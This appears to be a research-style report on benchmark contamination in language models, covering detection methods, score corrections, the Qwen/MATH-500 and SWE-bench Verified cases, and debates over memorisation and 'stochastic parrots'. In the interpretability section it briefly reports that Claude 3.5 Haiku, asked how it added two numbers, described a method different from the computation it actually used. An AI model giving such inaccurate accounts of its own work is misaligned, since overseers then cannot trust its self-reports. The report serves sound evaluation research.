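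Test questions can also leak into training through reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. This requires many problems with checkable answers, which benchmark questions have. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores, and have since corrected the error. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research had largely overlooked this stage.

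### How researchers look for leaks

The oldest method uses a program to compare each test question with the training data and flag any long run of shared words or characters. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and for matches of 50 characters for GPT-4. A developer can then compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 estimated that overlap might have raised its scores by as much as 8 points on one common-sense benchmark, PiQA, and as much as 14 on another, HellaSwag. OpenAI concluded that overlap had very little effect on GPT-4's results.

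Outsiders can rarely repeat these checks, because most companies keep their training data private. The checks can also raise false alarms. The reading test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the model trained on Wikipedia. The checks also miss most rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found, no filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and fewer than 1% of those from MBPP.

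Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a method that doesn't require the training data. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to assign that order a higher probability than any other, whereas a model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which. The researchers divide the file into blocks, typically 50, and calculate for each block:

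d = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

The method's main advantage is that its error rate is known. Without a leak, d should average zero across the blocks. If the average is clearly above zero, a standard statistical test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Oren and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity by planting test sets in the training data of a small model. They could reliably detect a set that appeared about four times, but not one that appeared once. They then checked four public models of the time against eight benchmarks and found little sign of leaks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on multilingual benchmarks and found leaks in every open model it tested except one. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. It also detects only copies that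 keep the original order, so it would miss questions scattered across many web pages.

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on, but they also assign high probability to any predictable sentence. Stronger versions of the test therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well this could work. They measured how often the method ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Methods that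 skip the reference models use less compute but often do no better than guessing.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why detection is difficult. A text that appears once among billions of documents leaves only a faint trace, and so much text on the web is repeated that a document outside the training data may largely overlap with one inside it. Reinforcement learning makes detection harder still. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that even a short round of it weakened the evidence that most detection methods rely on. Failing to find a leak is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

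A simpler check is to compare how a model handles questions written before and after its developers collected its training data, since it can't have trained on the later ones. Wu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the AIME, a yearly American mathematics contest. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It completed 20% of the 2024 problems word for word, but none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its release.

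Comparing scores across the cutoff is less reliable than comparing recitations, because the newer contest may be harder. Each set also has only 30 problems, so for a model that solves about 80% of them, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 20 points between two years. Hayes and colleagues describe a related problem in research on membership inference. Several studies reported good results, around 0.8, after using the cutoff date to separate training texts from other texts. But new texts differ from old ones in subject and style, so the methods may only have distinguished old texts from new ones.

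### GSM1k, a freshly written twin

The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale AI paid people to write new problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept 1,205, chosen to match the originals in number of steps and size of answers. They called the new set GSM1k and didn't publish it at first.

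A new test is useful for this comparison only if it is as hard as the original, so the researchers checked this in three ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved about as many new problems as old ones. Two models from before GSM8k's publication, which couldn't have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

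Some later models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. With sets of this size, a gap of about three points for a single model could be chance, so a consistent gap across a model family is more convincing than any one result.

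Either the leading developers had filtered their data better, or their models were good enough at arithmetic that a leak made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

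A gap between a model's scores on twin tests doesn't prove that questions leaked. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k questions tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8k problems in their training data, yet those models had almost no gap. Another model had a large gap but seemed not to have memorised the questions at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best. The comparison measures the combined effect of leaks and these other practices, which is usually what a reader of the score wants to know.

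### Correcting a score for leaked questions

Suppose that investigators know which questions leaked. Let c be the share of questions that leaked, m the fraction of those that the model gets right, and a its accuracy on the rest. The observed score s is a weighted average:

s = (1 − c)a + cm

Solving for the accuracy on unseen questions gives:

a = (s − cm)/(1 − c)

A model scored 80% on the accountancy exam. If 20% of the questions had leaked and the model got all of those right, its true accuracy was a = (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.75. The leak therefore added only five points to the score, even though it covered a fifth of the exam. In general, a leak raises the score by c(m − a), because a leaked answer helps only on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong. Here, the model would have answered three quarters of the leaked questions correctly without help.

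If the leak explains the whole score, a is zero and s = cm. Since m can't exceed 1, a score of 80% then requires at least 80% of the questions to have leaked. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing, which lowers the required share to 73%. The table shows the accuracy on unseen questions implied by an observed score of 80%.

| Share of questions leaked | If the model got all of those right | If it got 90% of those right |
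|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 79% |
| 20% | 75% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 0% | 40% |

The correction assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others, but they may be easier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions circulate more widely, while specialists write the hard ones in more controlled settings. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. If the leaked questions are easier, the unseen ones are harder than the exam as a whole, and the corrected figure understates what the model would have scored on a clean version of the exam. An incomplete search inflates the corrected figure, because the missed leaks are counted among the unseen questions and raise the model's accuracy on them. The correction also assumes that training on the leaked questions doesn't help with the others, which some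 recent experiments contradict.

### How much leaked copies add

Researchers measure the effect of a leak directly by planting test questions in training data. Bordt and colleagues did this with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the number of copies, the size of the model and the amount of training. One model had 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla. It answered 52% of questions correctly if they had not appeared in training, 68% if they had appeared four times, 82% after twelve appearances and 95% after 144. These results imply that if a fifth of a benchmark's questions had leaked four times each, the model's score would have risen by only about three points.

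Further training can erase the gain from leaked questions. Twelve copies raised a small model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount. Even 144 copies had no measurable effect after enough fresh text. Bordt and colleagues call this forgetting, and they also found it in OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They planted four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training, which raised scores by 17 points on average. The model lost 87% of that gain over the next 13% of the remaining training.

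Many current models are trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies early in training probably matter little. But the effect of leaked copies persisted when the researchers reused the same text instead of adding fresh text. It was also strongest for questions that appeared at intervals throughout training, as those from a famous benchmark copied across many websites might. And if a leak occurs in the last stage of training, little or no training follows to erase its effect.

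Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied tests in which a model must write out a solution instead of choosing an option. They planted between one and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in the training data of small models. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, while about 100 copies raised them to nearly 100%. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to roughly zero. One wrong word can also make a model stray from a long solution it is reciting. When the researchers had the models choose words more randomly, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

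The models couldn't do the mathematics at all, so they could only answer from memory. A more capable model might recall half of a solution and work out the rest, so the threshold of ten copies may not hold for it. The study also found that a single copy measurably raised the probability the model gave to the solutions, although it took many more copies to raise scores. A detection method can therefore find a real leak that hasn't affected the score.

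Leaks during later training can raise scores more. Wang and colleagues taught a Qwen model to reason step by step, and training without benchmark questions raised its average on six science and mathematics benchmarks by 11 points. Adding benchmark questions with worked answers from a stronger model raised the average by another 9 points. Brief reinforcement learning on benchmark questions, without worked answers, made no significant difference.

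Spiesberger and colleagues provide the best recent estimate of how much training on paraphrased questions raises scores. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples each, including four rewordings of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They then tested the models on 125 other MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training data. Accuracy on these questions was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on uncontaminated data.

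The correction formula fails when training on rewordings also raises scores on the unleaked questions. In a related experiment with more intensive training on rewordings, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both the leaked and unleaked halves of MuSR. An investigator comparing the halves would see no difference and conclude that the leak had no effect, although it had added about 20 points. So if the training data contained many rewordings, equal scores on leaked and unleaked questions are only weak evidence that a leak had no effect.

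Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect shallow generalisation, because training on one half of a benchmark improved results on the other half but not on a related benchmark. The evidence that the generalisation is shallow is mixed. On the test related to MuSR, Olmo 3 scored close to chance before and after training, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. Training on rewordings of MBPP raised scores on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like useful learning. Training on rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one set made the results worse.

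The estimate of 10 to 11 points also depends on a duplication rate from a different benchmark. The researchers measured how often duplicates of MBPP occur and applied that rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. The figure is best read as an example of what can happen when training data contains many imitations of a test, not as a correction for every benchmark. The researchers also warn against using their results to debunk the models' abilities.

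### Qwen and MATH-500

In 2025 several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, and the same procedure did little for Meta's Llama models. Wu and colleagues suspected that MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, had leaked into Qwen's training data.

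When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right final answer to 53.6%. Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any. This is very strong evidence of a leak, because guessing can't explain how Qwen reproduced the exact wording of so many problems.

The researchers then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have trained on. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards did not reliably improve them, and inverted rewards ruined them. The researchers attribute the effect of random rewards on memorised answers to the training method's limit on how far a single update can move a word's probability. If a word already has a probability of 85%, the upper limit is above 100% and never applies, so even random rewards tend to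 push the probability up. Memorised answers consist largely of such words, so training with random rewards makes the model more likely to recite them.

The leak is well established, but whether it explains the whole effect is less certain. The experiment on clean problems used plain arithmetic instead of competition problems and gave partial credit for near misses, so it differed from the MATH-500 experiment in more than the leak. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the model learning the expected answer format. These findings are reason to heavily discount claims that rest on Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500, especially gains from strange rewards. They are not reason to dismiss reinforcement learning, because correct rewards took Qwen beyond the best of 16 attempts it had made at each clean problem before training.

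### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI and a team of engineers selected from SWE-bench in 2024. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. Developers widely used the benchmark to show progress, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, explaining why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

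One reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. These flaws make models look worse than they are. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were close to impossible for a model with no inside knowledge, so such a model would struggle to score above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

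The other reason was contamination. To test what models could recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Remembering the original fix can also help a model solve a task whose description is incomplete, because the model can supply the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a setting that was added to the software only in a later version.

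Dropping the benchmark was a justified revision, as this report uses the term, because the faulty tests and the recited fixes are evidence independent of the scores. But OpenAI had weaker evidence for its claim that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a difference of 30 tasks, which is small enough that better recall could explain it. To show that it did, OpenAI would have needed to report how many of the suspicious tasks earlier models had already solved, or how much each model's score depended on recall.

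Scoring errors can distort a benchmark result more than leaked questions do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a popular program for grading MATH gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. Subtracting points for contamination without checking for such errors may make a score that is already too low even less accurate.

### How large a discount is reasonable

For a well-known public benchmark, these studies support subtracting between zero and about ten points from a score in most cases. Subtracting more requires specific evidence, such as Qwen's ability to recite MATH-500. An unsupported claim that the questions were online isn't enough to dismiss a high score, because the formula shows how much of the test would have to have leaked to explain it.

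How much leaked questions raise scores also depends on the model. In GSM1k, the models with the largest gaps were mostly small ones that scored unusually well for their size. Until such a model is tested on fresh questions, it is reasonable to assume it would score several points lower on them. Large models memorise more easily, but they also train on more fresh text and can answer more questions they haven't memorised. The evidence that leaks barely affect the leading models' scores comes from school arithmetic in 2024, and most planted-leak experiments since then have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. So any discount applied to the scores of today's leading models, even a discount of zero, has to be based on tests of those models.

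The right discount for leaked questions varies even more between benchmarks than between models. Old, public tests with a fixed format need the largest discount, especially if developers train on large amounts of similar material. Tasks with vague instructions and strict grading are also vulnerable, because remembering the original answer helps most when it can't be deduced from the question. A test that developers have never had access to needs no such discount, though it may have other faults.

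### Why a leak can distort the level but not the trend

Suppose that a fifth of a benchmark's questions leaked and that every model gets those questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%, and a successor with a true accuracy of 75% would score 80%. The observed improvement is 20 points, while the real one is 25. If the leaked share, c, stays constant, the change in the score equals the true change multiplied by (1 − c), so the leak makes the models look better than they are and their improvement look slightly slower.

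Leaked test questions create false progress only if they raise scores more for newer models than for older ones. This can happen because the web accumulates copies of popular tests and training datasets have expanded. The same leak can also help a larger model more. Bordt and colleagues found that four copies in the same training text added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. *The Benchmark Ceiling* holds that contamination makes apparent and actual progress diverge, and Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that some of the recent gains on reasoning tests come from a growing number of reworded test questions in training data. Neither has measured how much of any particular trend contamination explains. Researchers could measure this by giving a series of models the same new questions and checking whether scores rise as steeply as they did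 on the original test.

Even without such a test, the formula shows how much a growing leak can raise a score. If true accuracy stays at 75% while the leaked share grows from nothing to a fifth, the score rises by five points. For a score to go from 10% to 80% without any real improvement, about 78% of the questions would have to leak between the first model and the last. There is therefore most reason to suspect leaks when an old benchmark shows small gains, like the last six points on SWE-bench Verified, and least reason when scores rise sharply soon after a new benchmark appears.

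## Memorisation and imitation as explanations of success

Someone who has ruled out leaked questions can still object that a model only imitates. This can mean that the model is recalling a particular answer, that it relies on shallow patterns which will fail when the problem changes, or that it performs well without understanding anything. People often switch between these meanings within one argument, but each requires different evidence.

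Suppose the accountancy exam asks for the yearly depreciation of a machine that costs £50,000 and lasts five years, and the model correctly answers £10,000. If it recalled the answer, it will probably fail when an examiner changes the price to £60,000. If it learned only to divide the price by the number of years, it will get that version right, at £12,000. But it will fail once the examiner adds that the firm can sell the machine for £10,000 after five years, which lowers the answer to £10,000. If the model gets every such version right, a critic can still say that it doesn't understand what a machine is.

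| What "it only imitates" may mean | What this predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the answer | Success only where the answer is in the training text | Correct answers that nobody had written down |
| The model applies shallow patterns | Lower scores when the problem changes but is no harder | Steady scores on altered problems, or a general procedure inside the model |
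| The model doesn't understand | Nothing about scores, unless the critic names a task that requires understanding | Success on the named task, if there is one |

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro challenges anyone who dismisses a model's success as mimicry to say in advance what result would change their mind. The result should be measurable and should also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Critics who suspect recall or shallow patterns can easily name such a result, but those who deny understanding often can't, so their claim, even if true, gives forecasters no result to predict.

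### How much a model can store

A model can store only a limited amount of text. John Morris and colleagues measured the limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training hundreds of small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each. Storing English word for word takes at least a couple of bits per token even with excellent compression, so the model could hold roughly a thousandth of its training text.

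However, that thousandth is not a random sample. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that a larger Llama model had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, meaning it would reproduce a 50-token passage at least half the time. A model could store a famous exam question just as well, since many websites copy it. The storage limit therefore rules out recall as a general explanation of what models can do, but recall could still explain a model's answer to a well-known question.

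Researchers can also look for particular answers in the training data. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues reported that it got 80% of three-digit additions right when given some examples. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the sums and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which is not a mistake that reciting memorised sums would be likely to produce, so GPT-3 was evidently doing something other than recall.

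### Shallow patterns and altered problems

In 2019, those who suspected that BERT, a language model from Google, relied on shallow patterns were right. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* describes how Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested it on arguments. Each item contained a claim, a reason and two further statements, and the model had to choose the statement that made the argument valid. BERT scored 77%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

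Niven and Kao doubted that BERT could follow an argument. Each question in the test gave it a claim, a reason and two statements, one of them correct. They noticed that words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct statements, so they gave BERT only the two statements. It still scored 71%, though nobody can judge an argument without seeing it. When they rewrote the test so that these words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance, and they concluded that their own record result was meaningless. This is about as good as evidence for discounting a result gets, because it shows that the cue accounted for all of BERT's success above chance.

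Later models didn't fail so completely. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed a rule in each of eleven kinds of task. For example, they asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, so that 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. They also swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, and had models work with a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. They used separate control questions to check whether the models had understood the new rule. GPT-4 and the other models often did better than guessing under the changed rules, but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

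The gap shows that the models' skill depended partly on familiarity, but they may still have had a general procedure. Most people who add fluently in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least without time to practise.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8k, the school arithmetic test, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Many small models did worse on the new versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and new versions, which is hard to explain if it was remembering the answers.

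The researchers then added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, but some models subtracted them. GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63%, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step, fell from 95% to 77%. One small model's score fell by about 65 points. These results are good evidence that the models had learned a shallow pattern, roughly that every number in a school problem should be used. Children learn the same pattern, and the study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from it how far the models fell short of people.

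In 2025 researchers had to change problems more cleverly to make the best models fail. For *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and a Gemini reasoning model about 13, partly because they sometimes applied the old method anyway. The altered problems may also have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to habit. *Recitation over Reasoning*, by Kai Yan and colleagues, also published in 2025, found that changing a phrase in primary-school problems could cut the scores of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

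Models of 2026 have done well on problems that aren't variants of familiar ones. FrontierMath consists of new problems written by mathematicians and mostly kept off the web. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI commissioned many of the problems and has had access to most of them, so the test was less secret for its models than for others. Even so, anyone who wants to cite the kiwi problem as evidence against a model of late 2026 should run that test again, which costs very little.

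### What models compute when they add or plan

Besides altering problems, researchers can test for a general procedure by looking inside the model. The clearest example comes from a very small network, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest. After much more training on the same sums, it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers found that it had come to represent each number as an angle and to add the angles by trigonometry. The network had moved from recall to a general procedure, so evidence that a model memorised early in training doesn't show how it works at the end.

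Large models are much harder to interpret than small ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. So the model calculated the answer, but imitated how people explain addition when it described its method.

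The same team looked for planning in rhymed couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". A program that predicts one word at a time can therefore choose a later word first and write towards it. The team could make good sense of what the model did on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases don't establish how often it plans this way.

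Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that arithmetic in several open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, depended on a large collection of neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result falling within a certain range. No single pattern gave the answer, but enough of them together usually did. It is hard to say whether this supports the suspicion that models rely on shallow patterns, because each pattern is shallow but the collection handles sums the model has never seen. Only further tests can show forecasters where such a collection stops working, for example with longer numbers.

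### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known argument that language models don't understand is older than ChatGPT. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker wants to get across. Bender and Koller write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can be used to convey. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. They argue that a model trained only on text gets many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so it can't learn how the two match up. More text doesn't help, because it only adds examples of *e*.

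"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts it and takes over one side of the conversation. It can manage small talk. But when the woman on the other island describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only repeat praise it has seen before, because it doesn't know what rope or coconuts are. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help.

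The weak point in Bender and Koller's argument is the idea that text carries too little information about anything outside it. People write about ropes because of what ropes do, so a long enough record of their messages reveals a lot about what ropes can hold, what cuts them and what could replace them. Bender and Koller accept that models learn an incomplete reflection of meaning but think it would fail in new situations, and tests can show whether it does.

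Their argument also applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. They say that a system might learn some meaning from pictures paired with text, or from tests that state what a piece of code should output. Companies now train models on images, people's ratings and code that the model runs, so most current models fall outside the argument.

Even if the argument is sound and does apply, it sets no limit on what a model can do. Its conclusion, that the model hasn't learned meaning, implies failure at a task only if we add the premise that the task can't be done without meaning. Bender and Koller show how easily one can give up this premise. They write that if translation systems trained on unpaired text in two languages became really accurate, the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about any task once a model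 has done it.

Bender and Koller did make testable claims in places. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations, none of which gave the right answer. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3 was such a model, and it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right. OpenAI published that result a few weeks before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented their paper. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the failed prediction against later versions of the argument. Bender and Koller could reply that addition turned out not to need meaning, but they deserve some credit for naming a task that a model could then pass.

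### Stochastic parrots

The following year, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper was mainly about the costs and harms of ever larger models, but it also said that such models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. Nobody had listed those tasks beforehand, so the claim set no real limit, and any task at which a model newly succeeded could be counted as one of them.

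Sympathetic readers now tend to make a narrower claim. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) takes "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and without accountability. Giving a chatbot access to live train times makes it more useful, he says, but changes little at the level of meaning. He finds it harder to accept the paper's statement that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies tune their models to please an imagined reader. On Salvaggio's reading, a system could be a stochastic parrot and still outperform every human expert, so the label wouldn't help predict how many mistakes the system will make, though it would matter for deciding who is responsible for them.

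Bender has sometimes claimed more than that. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that a model's correct output is correct "just by chance", and compared using a model to consulting a Magic 8 ball. She may have meant that nothing in the process is designed to make the output true. But the claim is false if it is about how often models are right, because a model that scores 95% on arithmetic is right far more often than random answers would be.

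The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the best current defence of looking past a machine's output. He was responding to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They judge a machine by how it talks and solves problems, as we judge other people. This method, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, is close to Turing's.

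Maudlin objects, in the comments there, that besides seeing how people behave, we know that they work roughly as we do and, usually, that they aren't looking up the answers on a phone. His example of good replies without intelligence is a huge look-up table, much like Ned Block's. He argues that it therefore isn't prejudice to draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and in a machine.

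Maudlin is right that how a system works is evidence, but some of that evidence counts against his view. The storage measurements show that a language model isn't a table of its training text, and studies of its internals have found calculations that work on new cases. Maudlin says it doesn't matter that the table would be impossibly large, since one can still imagine it. That is fair if the subject is the concept of intelligence. But size matters for predicting whether a model will solve the next problem, because any table that could actually exist would have no entry for some problems.

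The commentary also answers the complaint that AI systems have no model of the world, arguing that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This definition turns a philosophical complaint into one researchers can test, much as the changed chess rules did. Critics who mean more by a world model, such as a connection to physical things, won't accept this definition, but they would have to explain what difference that connection makes to a system's answers.

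*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of excerpts from the commentary, calls hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" a dogmatic commitment to scepticism. That describes some critics well, but not Niven and Kao, who predicted that BERT's score would fall and then showed that it did. It also doesn't answer Marcus, who objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, as Walsh and Johnson do, to inferring general intelligence from benchmark scores. That objection is about breadth, and wider testing could settle much of it.

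### Unsolved problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is a much stronger test of recall than an altered one, provided it really is unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, a colleague who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the solutions were already in the literature.

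Removing the credit for solving the problems was right, as anyone could check by reading the papers. Finding the solutions still deserved credit. That is useful in itself, since Bloom knows the field well and had missed them.

The episode was a poor guide to what happened next. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, admits that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights.

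A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is in effect a claim about how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checkers.

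A model can recall a proof only if somebody has already written it. A comment under Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an announcement that a mathematician named Alessandro Masullo may have found a far shorter proof some months before Claude did. If he did, he deserves credit for being first. But recall would explain Claude's proof only if Masullo's had been available to the model and the two followed the same argument, and nobody has shown either.

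The exponent of matrix multiplication is a clearer case in one respect, because a system that echoed the literature would have given a different answer from the one reported. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Decades of research had brought the best known value down from 3 to about 2.37, and many experts expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

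This doesn't show that the models invented every idea they used. New proofs nearly always combine known techniques, and the models' proofs may too. But if combining patterns is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, "it only combines patterns" is no longer a reason to expect models to fail on new problems.

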